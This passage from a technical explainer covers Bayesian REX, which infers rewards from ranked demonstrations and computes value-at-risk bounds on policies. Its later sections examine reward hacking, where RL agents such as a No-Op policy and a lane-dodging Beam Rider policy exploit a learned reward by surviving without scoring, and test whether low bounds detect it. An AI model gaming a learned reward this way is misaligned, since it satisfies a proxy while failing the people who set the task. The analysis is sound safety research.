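For 12 demonstrations of 1,000 steps and 100,000 samples, the first method takes 1.2 billion passes through the network. The second takes 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications, which are trivial for a computer. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about 5 minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to train the features. They estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor for a single sample, because it would have to train a new agent for each proposed reward.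 At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

### Rankings against expert demonstrations

Brown and colleagues compared the two methods on small tasks, where Bayesian IRL is computationally feasible. They generated 100 random 6×6 grids with four features and trained a policy on the mean reward from each posterior. The numbers below are average policy losses, which measure how much less value a policy achieves than the best possible one.

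| Method and demonstrations | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal runs | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, poor runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, poor runs with ranking | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal runs ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

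The poor runs came from an agent acting at random. With 20 of them ranked correctly, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006, slightly better than Bayesian IRL with 20 optimal runs. Bayesian IRL had a loss of 3.078 with the poor runs because it treated the random behaviour as near-perfect. A version given labels for the good and bad runs had a loss of 0.843 at best.

Bayesian REX fails with only two ranked runs, because they provide a single comparison, which rules out only half of the possible weights. Given two optimal runs, Bayesian IRL can learn from up to 40 decisions, each showing that one action was at least as good as the alternatives. Bayesian IRL also does better when all the demonstrations are optimal. Ranking them above random runs lets Bayesian REX estimate the reward roughly, but its loss stops improving at 0.034, probably because more comparisons of the same kind add little information.

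### Atari scores

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX, with the correct ranking. They trained one agent on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
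| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the mean and MAP labels. Its separate evaluations of the trained policies agree with the main text for Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but not for Beam Rider, where the two scores are close anyway.)

Both agents beat the best demonstration in every game, and the agent trained on the mean reward beat T-REX in three of the five. This doesn't show that sampling produces better rewards, because Bayesian REX also trained its features on extra tasks and gave the agent the raw reward, while T-REX passed the reward through a sigmoid first. Enduro offers a more informative comparison between two rewards from the same posterior, based on the same features and ranking. The agent scored 488 with the mean reward and 135 with the most probable one.

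### How much to trust each comparison

A posterior depends on its assumptions, and β is one of the most important. In the shooting game with β = 1 instead of 5, the ranking has a probability of 0.31 under the true reward, where a life is worth five aliens, and 0.35 under a wrong reward, where it is worth two. The wrong reward fits better, even though it misorders A and B, because it separates both from C by a wide margin. With β = 50, which Brown and colleagues used on the grids, the wrong reward would be billions of times less probable than the true one.

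They used β = 1 for Atari, but the effect of this value depends on the size of the feature counts. In Breakout, the predicted returns of two partly trained agents that score 28 and 41 points differ by 3.3 on average, so the better run would be preferred with a probability of 96%. In Enduro, the predicted returns of two agents that score 145 and 200 differ by 102, so the probability would be practically 100%.

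This confidence is harmless when every label is correct, as in these experiments. But if someone ranks two Enduro runs in the wrong order and their true returns differ by 102, that one mistake divides the likelihood of the true reward by e¹⁰². Online workers got about 41% of the Enduro pairs wrong in the T-REX experiments, so we shouldn't expect a sensible posterior from those labels at this setting.

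Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested the choice of β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using small grids and simulated people of varying reliability. Setting β too high did much more damage than setting it too low. Their proofs explain why. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones for any β, so a low value only widens the posterior, but if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises.

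Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β by asking people to judge behaviour under a known reward and counting their mistakes. In a study with seven people, this helped with demonstrations, which a slippery control interface had made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The study used simple grids, though, and long videos are harder to compare.

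A known reward is useful because rankings normally cannot separate β from the scale of the weights: doubling β and halving every weight leaves the likelihood the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that β cannot be identified without such a calibration reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which adapts language models to individual preferences, instead fixes the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1, and samples the temperature 1/β together with them.

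Bayesian REX also fixes the scale of the weights, so it could sample β in the same way. But it would need labels that sometimes conflict to estimate β well. If some reward orders every pair correctly, a higher β always makes the ranking more probable under that reward, and only the prior limits β.

Conflicting labels also contain information that a perfect ranking lacks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could reveal about a reward. If people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one run is than another. If they never make mistakes, the learner gets only the order of the runs. From A being better than B and B better than C, it can't determine whether a policy that always produces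 B is better than one that produces A half the time and C the other half.

### The prior and the length of a run

The Atari prior excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return and treats all other weights of length 1 as equally likely. (The formula in the paper's appendix tests whether an exponential is negative, which is impossible, but the intended rule is clear from the accompanying text.) Brown and colleagues argue that this rule only shifts the returns, because multiplying the reward by a constant or adding a constant to it (an affine transformation) does not change the ranking likelihood.

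This is wrong in general. Multiplying the reward changes the likelihood, as the examples with different values of β show. Adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises the return of a run by c times its length, so the difference between two runs changes by

$$c\,(T_j - T_i)$$

which is zero only if the runs are equally long. Suppose that run A has a return of 3 and run B a return of 1, so that A is preferred with a probability of 0.88. If both last 1,000 steps, adding 0.01 per step gives returns of 13 and 11, and the probability is still 0.88. If B lasts only 800 steps, the returns are 13 and 9, and the probability rises to 0.98. Subtracting 0.01 per step instead would make both returns −7 and the probability one half.

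The results of Skalse and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. They show that comparisons of complete runs cannot detect potential shaping if all the starting states have the same potential, because the shaping changes every return by the same amount. Adding a constant reward to each step also changes every return equally if the runs never end, but not if they end at different times.

T-REX mostly avoids the effect of run length by training on clips of equal length, but Bayesian REX computes its likelihood from whole runs, and in most Atari games better players survive longer. A small positive reward per step therefore makes the ranking more probable. The prior also favours a positive reward per step, because weights that penalise each step tend to give the worst run a negative return. Together, the likelihood and the prior favour rewarding an agent for staying alive, which an idle agent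 might exploit.

The rest of the prior also matters, because a ranking of 12 runs constrains the 64 weights in at most 11 directions. In the other 53, the posterior is essentially the prior, apart from the requirement that the weights have length 1. The prior isn't neutral, because if the network produces one feature on a scale ten times larger than the others, that feature will have ten times as much influence on a typical reward.

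### Whether the walk has gone far enough

MCMC gives correct samples if it runs forever, but a short walk may explore only part of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that their walk covers the posterior quickly if the prior is uniform and the largest possible reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. This limit on rewards changes the posterior, because smaller rewards with the same β amount to assuming a less reliable demonstrator, although they argue that the limit is harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy.

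Brown and colleagues list this property, called fast mixing, among the assumptions of Bayesian REX, but a rough calculation suggests some caution. For most games, they changed each weight by about 0.005 at a time, so each step moves the full set of 64 weights a distance of about 0.04. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes about 600 accepted steps to cover a distance of 1, which is half the distance between opposite sets of weights. In 200,000 steps, the walk can do this only a few hundred times. Discarding the first 5,000 steps and keeping every twentieth one leaves 9,750 samples, but far fewer independent ones. There are enough to estimate the mean well, but the estimate is less reliable for the lowest few per cent of a policy's possible values, which the safety checks depend on.

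With little compute, the learner can run several walks from different starting points and check whether they cover the same range. Bajgar and colleagues tested ValueWalk with a standard measure that is close to 1 when the walks agree, and got at most 1.01 on a small grid. For Bayesian REX, each additional walk takes only minutes.

### What frozen features leave out

Every sampled reward uses the same 64 features, so the posterior does not capture uncertainty about the features. Brown and colleagues tested how much the features matter by training them in different ways. When they trained the features on only the self-supervised tasks, agents scored 0 on Enduro and less than 200 on Beam Rider, whichever reward the agents used. Agents did reasonably well on all five games when the features were trained on only the ranking task, and they scored about 1,400 or more on Space Invaders, better than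 with all five tasks. No training method was best on every game, and a user without the true score could not have known which to choose.

The features are learned from the same demonstrations that the posterior then uses as evidence, which probably makes the posterior too confident. The features also capture whatever accompanies progress in those demonstrations. Many of the Breakout features changed steadily as the game went on, so a reward function based on them can easily reward the passing of time.

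A missing feature is worse because the sampled reward functions cannot differ on it. If the features in Tien and colleagues' feeding task left out the food, none of a hundred thousand sampled reward functions would account for a spill.

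## Computing a lower bound on a policy's value

A learner with thousands of sampled rewards can score any policy under each of them. The average score estimates how good the policy is. A low percentile of the scores shows how bad the policy could be if the true reward is one of the less favourable ones that fit the ranking. A policy that exploits an error in one reward may have a high average score, but its score at the low percentile will be poor if other plausible rewards don't share the error.

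Brown and colleagues define the task formally. Given a policy π, ranked demonstrations D and a small probability δ, the learner must find a number L such that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge L(\pi, D)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where J(π) is the policy's value under the true reward. With δ = 0.05, the true value should be at least L with 95% probability. The policy can come from anywhere, including a hand-written program. Minus a million would usually satisfy the condition, so a useful bound must also be as high as possible.

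### When the rewards are visible

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem, called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Someone has recordings of an old policy, including the reward at every step, and wants to know how well a new policy would do before running it. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, point out that the new policy needs a lower bound on its value that holds with a chosen level of confidence, not just a high estimate.

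The standard method, importance sampling, multiplies the return of each recording by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which gives more weight to recordings that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If X₁, …, Xₙ are the reweighted returns and each lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

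$$J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n X_i - B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 recordings, returns between 0 and 10, and an average return of 6, the bound is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. But the weights can make B very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanna and colleagues therefore settle for approximate bounds, which they compute by resampling the data and learning a model of the environment.

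A learner with ranked demonstrations has no returns to put into the inequality. As Brown notes in his dissertation, it usually doesn't know the demonstrator's policy either, so it can't compute the weights. In off-policy evaluation, the uncertainty comes from having a limited sample, and more recordings reduce it. When the reward is unknown, running the policy more times doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the runs show what the policy does but not what that behaviour is worth.

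### From feature counts to a percentile

Bayesian REX computes its bound in five steps:

1. Run the policy 100 times and add up the features in each run.
2. Average the 100 totals to estimate the policy's feature counts Φ(π).
3. Multiply the feature counts by every sampled weight vector, which gives one possible value w · Φ(π) per sample.
4. Sort these values from lowest to highest.
5. Read off the value 5% of the way up the list.

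The result is the 0.05 value at risk (0.05-VaR), a term from finance. In the talk *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum gives the example of an investment whose worst 5% of outcomes are losses of more than $500. Its value at risk is −$500.

These steps take little compute because the reward is a weighted sum of features. With 9,750 samples of 64 weights, the third step takes 624,000 multiplications, and the bound is the 488th lowest value. If the rewards had no features in common, the learner would have to evaluate the policy separately under each reward.

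Running the policy is the step that takes the most resources, and it may be dangerous. Brown's example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift a patient out of bed. Its owner wants the bound before the robot touches a patient, so the 100 runs have to take place in a simulator or with a dummy.

The 5% refers to uncertainty about the reward, not to bad luck in a particular run, because each sorted value is already an average over 100 runs. A robot that lifts 99 patients perfectly and drops one can therefore have a good bound if the average outcome is good under nearly every sampled reward.

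### A worked example

In this example, a game has two features, the number of hits and the number of minutes the player stays alive. Three demonstrations have feature counts of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 5), ranked from worst to best. Only five rewards are possible, which keeps the arithmetic short. Each is a weight vector of length 1, identified by its angle. At 0° only hits count, and at 90° only minutes count. The prior gives all five rewards the same probability, and β, the assumed reliability of the ranking, is 1.

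The 0° reward gives the demonstrations returns of 1, 2 and 4. The three pairs differ by 1, 2 and 3, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 to their correct orders, and the product is 0.61. The −30° reward, which adds reward for hits and subtracts it for time, gives smaller differences of 0.37, 0.73 and 1.10, so the probabilities are 0.59, 0.68 and 0.75, and the product is 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.75 for 45°, 0.61 for 90° and 0.30 for 120°. Dividing each product by the sum of all five, 2.57, gives the posterior.

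The two policies to evaluate are idling, which survives for 30 minutes without scoring a hit, and good play, which scores 10 hits in 10 minutes.

| Reward | Weight of a hit | Weight of a minute | Posterior | Value of idling (0, 30) | Value of good play (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0.87 | −0.50 | 0.116 | −15.0 | 3.7 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.238 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.291 | 21.2 | 14.1 |
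| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.238 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.116 | 26.0 | 3.7 |

Idling has a posterior mean value of 14.6, and good play has 9.7, so an agent choosing between them by the mean reward would idle. Good play has the higher 5th-percentile bound, at 3.7 compared with −15 for idling. Each bound is the policy's lowest value, because that value has a probability above 5%. The probability is 11.6% for idling and 23% for good play, whose lowest value occurs under two rewards.

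The bound for idling is so low because the demonstrations don't separate survival time from hits. In all three, the number of minutes survived is one more than the number of hits, so we can't tell from the ranking which feature matters. All five rewards rank the demonstrations correctly. They differ only on behaviour that separates the two features, and idling is an extreme case.

These bounds depend heavily on the prior. The Atari prior forbids a negative return for the worst demonstration. Under the −30° reward, that return is 0.87 − 1.00 = −0.13, so the prior would exclude the only reward under which idling scores badly. The bound for idling would then rise from −15 to 0, still below the bound for good play, but by 4 points instead of 19.

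A bound of 3.7 also has no natural unit, since fixing the length of the weights at 1 is only a convention. It is meaningful only when compared with another policy under the same samples. Brown and colleagues' definition allows such comparisons because the learner can bound any statistic of the policy and the reward, such as the gain over the best demonstration. Good play has six more hits and five more minutes than the best demonstration, which is an improvement under all five rewards. Idling has four fewer hits and 25 more minutes, which is worse under the −30° and 0° rewards, so the probability that idling is worse than the best demonstration is 35%.

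### Errors in the feature counts

The calculation treats the feature counts as exact, but they are only estimates from 100 runs. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019) accounts for the estimation error by putting an interval around each feature count. It uses the lower end of the interval for features with a positive weight and the upper end for features with a negative weight.

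Suppose hits and minutes each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. Their averages over 100 runs then have a standard error of 0.5, so an interval of two standard errors on either side of the average is 9 to 11 for each feature. Under the −30° reward, the cautious value of good play is 0.87 × 9 − 0.50 × 11 = 2.3, compared with 3.7 before. The value under the 120° reward falls by the same amount, so the bound becomes 2.3.

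This assumes that every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction at once, which is very pessimistic with 64 features. A less pessimistic method is to compute each run's return under a given reward and use the standard error of those 100 returns. With either method, more runs reduce this part of the uncertainty.

### Bounding the loss against the best policy

Bayesian REX grew out of a method for ordinary, unranked demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bounded a policy's loss compared with the best policy for the same reward:

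$$\text{loss}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)$$

A loss is easier to interpret than a value because a loss of zero means the policy is perfect, while a low value might mean the policy is bad or the task is hard. But computing the loss requires the best policy for every sampled reward. Bayesian IRL already computes those policies to draw its samples, so on a small grid the loss takes little extra computation. On Atari games, finding all those policies would take too much computation, so Bayesian REX bounds the value instead.

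Since a high loss is bad, Brown and Niekum look at the top of the sorted list instead of the bottom. They also allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the 950th loss is the natural estimate of the 95th percentile, but it is too low about half the time. The number of samples below the true percentile varies like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. It has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Brown and Niekum therefore take a value further up the list, at position

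$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where N is the number of samples, α is the percentile (0.95 here) and z is the number of standard deviations needed for confidence 1 − δ (1.645 for 95%). This gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, which rounds up to the 961st value. Here α sets how bad a case to guard against, while δ is the chance that random sampling has made the estimate too low. The formula approximates the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve. Brown's dissertation uses the exact distribution, which makes almost no difference with 1,000 samples.

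The later paper *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) divides the loss by the gap between the best policy's value and a random one's. If the best policy is worth 10, a random one 2 and the robot's policy 9, the normalised loss is 1/8, or 12.5%. A user can then set a limit of, say, 10% without knowing the reward units, and the robot keeps requesting demonstrations until its upper bound on the normalised loss falls below that limit. On 5×5 grids with four features, five or six demonstrations brought the bounds close to zero, and the true loss almost never exceeded them.

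### One demonstration against 23,146

Brown and Niekum tested their bounds on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain. They compared their bounds with an earlier guarantee by Syed and Schapire, which uses a Hoeffding-style inequality to work out how accurately demonstrations reveal the expert's feature counts. They applied both kinds of bound to policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that held |
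|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

According to Brown and Niekum, the Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that theirs reached with one. (The formula printed in their appendix, with eight features and a discount factor of 0.9, gives about 12,000, which hardly changes the comparison.)

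The Hoeffding-style bounds in the table are uninformative because they exceed the largest possible loss. Each square has one type of terrain, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, so the rewards of two squares can differ by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can therefore lose more than 10. At the rate it shrinks in the table, the Hoeffding-style bound would fall below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

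However, the two bounds depend on different assumptions. The Hoeffding-style bound holds for any weights, however implausible. Brown and Niekum's bound is more efficient because it assumes a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, so a single run with 100 decisions provides 100 pieces of evidence about the reward.

In a simulated driving task, the demonstrator drove for 100 steps without collisions, changing lanes at random. Brown and Niekum then bounded the loss of three hand-made policies. For comparison, they also computed a worst-case bound, the largest gap between a policy and the demonstration in any single feature count.

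| Policy | Collisions | 95th percentile bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

By the worst-case bound, the safe driver is the riskiest of the three. That driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the bound allows for a reward in which this could be all that matters. Collisions are rarer than time in a lane, so they produce smaller gaps. Sampling avoids this mistake because it gives low probability to rewards that heavily penalize the right lane, which the demonstrator kept entering. The test is easy, with three very different policies and six features, but it shows why an absolute worst case is a poor guide when some rewards are implausible.

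### What the 95% means

The statement that the true value exceeds L with 95% probability can mean two things. If L is a confidence bound, the true reward is fixed and the demonstrations are random. Whatever the true reward is, the bound would hold in at least 95% of repetitions if people produced new demonstrations and rankings each time. Hoeffding's inequality provides a bound of this kind. If L is a credible bound, the demonstrations are fixed and the reward is uncertain, and the bound holds under rewards that make up 95% of the posterior. Trinh and colleagues write their condition this way, as an explicit probability given the demonstrations.

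The sampling methods provide 95% credible bounds. If someone drew many true rewards at random from the prior, and people ranked demonstrations exactly as the model assumes, the bounds would hold at least 95% of the time on average. For a particular true reward, they might fail much more than 5% of the time.

In the game with five rewards, suppose the −30° reward is the true one, so idling is worth −15. If three people rank the demonstrations independently and all agree, the learner multiplies the probabilities for all three sets of labels. The −30° reward orders every pair correctly, but by small margins, so the model predicts that people with this reward will sometimes disagree. Their agreement therefore lowers the posterior probability of the −30° reward from 11.6% to 2.9%. This is less than 5%, so the bound for idling jumps from −15 to 0, which is wrong. If these people never make mistakes,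 the bound will be wrong every time, and asking more people will not help. The extra labels contain no new information about idling and change the bound only because of the rate of mistakes assumed in the model.

Brown and Niekum's grid results are less reassuring in this light. They drew the true rewards at random from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and the demonstrations were optimal, which matched the model's assumption. The high accuracy confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the reward for a real task, such as lifting a patient, isn't drawn from a uniform distribution.

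The policy under evaluation also affects how often the bounds hold. When Brown and Niekum replaced an optimal policy's actions with bad ones in more and more squares, accuracy after one demonstration fell for all but the 99th percentile bound. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for a policy that was wrong in 64 of the 81 squares. The bounds are meant to identify bad policies, but they are least reliable for those policies when there are few demonstrations.

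### Correlated samples

The formula for k assumes that the samples are independent, but each step of a random walk starts from the previous one. Brown and Niekum ran their walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth after that, leaving 495 samples. For the 99th percentile, the formula selects the 494th of the 495 values. If fewer than 299 of the samples were effectively independent, even the largest value would not be high enough for 95% confidence.

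Bayesian REX uses the 5th percentile without correction. If its 9,750 samples were independent, applying the same formula to the bottom of the list would replace the 488th lowest value with the 453rd, a small change. But the samples may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent ones. With 300, the formula selects the 10th lowest, which corresponds to about the 325th lowest of 9,750. How much this lowers the bound depends on how spread out the lowest values are. The drop could be large for a policy like idling, whose value varies widely across the sampled rewards.

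This correction accounts only for random error in sampling from the posterior. It can't help if the walk has missed a region of plausible rewards or if the posterior is wrong.

### Overconfidence in noisy demonstrations

Brown and Niekum deliberately produced a wrong posterior. They simulated a demonstrator who took the best action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, and varied the demonstrator's reliability parameter (β in the Boltzmann model, which they call c). When β was above 1 and at most 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. At 50 they were even tighter, but the true loss often exceeded them. A value of 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier studies used for expert demonstrations.

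If a random action is worth 0.1 less than the best one under the true reward, the modeled demonstrator chooses it e⁻¹ = 0.37 times as often as the best action at a reliability of 10, but only e⁻⁵, or about 1/150, times as often at 50. After several such choices, the posterior moves to rewards under which the random actions were correct. The sampled rewards agree closely, which makes the bound tight even though those rewards are wrong.

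A bound's tightness is therefore not evidence that the bound is good. With rankings, too high a β can likewise make a lower bound on value too high. Brown and Niekum left the question of how to choose β for a particular demonstrator to future work. If β is uncertain, Bayesian REX can quickly compute the bound at several values, and the lowest result is the safest to use.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

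The jump from −15 to 0 in the idling example also shows a weakness of VaR. VaR depends on where the worst 5% of the posterior ends, not on how low the values within it are. After three people agree on the ranking, there is still a 2.9% probability that idling is worth −15, but the bound is 0 and would still be 0 if that value were −15,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 5%. For idling, that 5% consists of 2.86% at −15 and another 2.14% at the next lowest value, 0:

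$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{0.0286 \times (-15) + 0.0214 \times 0}{0.05} = -8.6$$

With one or two people's rankings, both measures are −15. Adding a third person's ranking raises VaR to 0 but CVaR only to −8.6. CVaR is never higher than VaR at the same level, and it changes gradually as evidence accumulates. It is also easier to optimise, and Brown's dissertation uses it to train cautious policies.

Brown and Niekum chose VaR because it is widely used and easy to compute from samples, and they note that CVaR could replace it. CVaR seems better for detecting a policy that is disastrous under a few plausible rewards, but it is harder to estimate. The coin-toss argument behind the formula for k works for percentiles but not for averages of extreme values. If the samples are equivalent to 300 independent ones, the worst 5% is about 15 samples, and a single extreme reward can change their average considerably.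 CVaR also depends most on the least probable rewards, whose probabilities are sensitive to the prior and β.

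## Flagging a policy that exploits the learned reward

If a policy exploits an error that only some of the sampled rewards share, its mean return can be high while its 5th-percentile bound is low. Brown and colleagues tested whether this combination reveals reward hacking in Atari games, using an obviously useless policy called No-Op ("no operation"), which never moves or fires. In Beam Rider, it survives until the emulator ends the game after 99,994 steps, but it scores no points.

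They compared No-Op with four checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved at different stages of training on the true score.

| Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th-percentile bound | True score | Steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| Checkpoint B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| Checkpoint C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| Checkpoint D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
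| No-Op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Both the mean and the bound put the four checkpoints in the right order. No-Op ranks as the best of the five policies by the mean but by far the worst by the bound.

### Why the predicted returns spread out

If Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights, the variance of a policy's predicted returns is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[w \cdot \Phi(\pi)\big] = \Phi(\pi)^\top\, \Sigma_w\, \Phi(\pi)$$

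The ranking determines some combinations of weights fairly precisely and leaves others almost unconstrained. If a policy's value depends on the well-determined combinations, it varies little across the samples. A policy whose feature counts are unlike the demonstrations' usually has a value that depends on the unconstrained combinations, so its value varies widely across the samples.

In the earlier example with hits and minutes alive, good play combines the two features much as the demonstrations did, and its predicted returns have a standard deviation of about 4. Idling combines them differently, and the standard deviation of its predicted returns is about 15.

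*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) derives a similar result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of a policy, and the penalty grows with

$$\big\|(\Sigma_D + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\,(\Phi(\pi) - v)\big\|$$

Here Φ(π) is the policy's average features, Σ_D measures how much the compared examples differ in each direction, λ is a small constant, and v is a reference point. The penalty is largest for a policy that differs from the reference in directions where the compared examples vary little. The reference matters because comparisons can be used to infer only differences in reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar confidence set for language models and evaluates behaviour by the worst reward in the set.

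Run length matters as much as unfamiliar behaviour. If a policy does the same thing for twice as long, its feature counts double, and so do the mean and the spread. In Beam Rider, the gap between the mean and the bound is 26 for checkpoint D and 64 times as wide, at 1,660, for No-Op. But No-Op runs 34 times as long, so its gap per step is only about 1.9 times as wide. No-Op's bound is low because its mean reward per step is only 0.001, against 0.019 for checkpoint D, which is far too little to offset the spread over 100,000 steps.

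### Useless policies that pass and good policies that fail

The same test fails on Seaquest, where it ranks No-Op above every checkpoint. No-Op again survives for 99,994 steps and scores 0, but its mean is 2,472 and its bound is 843, while no checkpoint has a bound above 25.4. The gap between No-Op's mean and bound is 1,629, almost the same as in Beam Rider, but here its mean reward per step is 0.025, about the same as the checkpoints'. Under the Seaquest posterior, the reward is therefore little more than a fixed amount for each step survived. This may be because score rose with survival time in the demonstrations, as it does in the checkpoints, whose true scores are all between 0.31 and 0.39 points per step. If so, the ranking could hardly show whether points or survival mattered.

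Breakout produced a false alarm. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points, about ten times as many as the best checkpoint, but its mean of 98.2 and bound of −370.2 fit the pattern that is supposed to indicate reward hacking. Brown and colleagues point out that the best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration reached the top layers of bricks. The ranking therefore doesn't rule out that the player should hit only the lower layers.

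No-Op, which never releases the ball in Breakout and so scores nothing, had a mean of 41.2 and a bound of 1.0. Its bound was lower than those of three checkpoints but higher than that of checkpoint A, which scores 1.9 points. Per step, the gap between mean and bound was smaller for No-Op than for checkpoint D, presumably because every demonstration starts with an untouched wall of bricks. For the MAP policy, which plays excellently, the gap per step was seven times as wide as for D, so by this measure that policy was much less familiar than No-Op.

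In an earlier version of the experiment, Brown and Niekum got the opposite result on Breakout, with a bound of 75.7 for the MAP policy and −134.9 for No-Op, whose mean was 6,256. They had used different features, a different prior and a longer No-Op run, and without the true score nobody could have known which version to believe. The earlier bounds misranked policies in other games. In Enduro, the policy with the highest score, 570, had the lowest bound, below that of a checkpoint that scored 8. In Beam Rider, the policy trained on the mean reward had a bound of 61.2 and scored 879, while the best checkpoint had a bound of 9.6 and scored 2,619.

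In the later Beam Rider experiments, Brown and colleagues also tested a less obvious hack. An early version of their method had produced a policy that steps left and right between two of the enemies' firing lanes, which keeps it alive for a very long time without scoring. They compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with those of two others.

| Policy | Mean | Bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
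| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the MAP reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| Dodges between firing lanes | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

The test flagged the dodging policy, but it ranked the policy trained on the MAP reward above a policy that scored three times as much. All three runs were the same length, so survival time can't explain the error. Stopping at 2,000 steps may exaggerate the error, though, because over whole games the policy trained on the MAP reward survives much longer and scores more than 5,000.

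The table below compares No-Op with the range of the four checkpoints in each game to show how often the bound adds information beyond the mean.

| Game | No-Op mean | Checkpoint means | No-Op bound | Checkpoint bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | 17.1 to 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | 324.7 to 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 |
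| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 24.3 to 56.0 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 45.1 to 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 |

No-Op's bound is lower than every checkpoint's in Beam Rider, Enduro and Space Invaders. But in Enduro and Space Invaders its mean is lower too, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject it. In those two games, both the bounds and the means put all seven tested policies in the right order, including some that played far better than any demonstration. Beam Rider is the only game where the bound fully corrected a mistake made by the mean.

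### Long runs that look good

One of the researchers also played Space Invaders in eight different ways, some of them deliberately bad. The predicted returns depended heavily on how long each run lasted.

| Way of playing | True score | Steps | Bound, whole run | Bound, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays as well as possible | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
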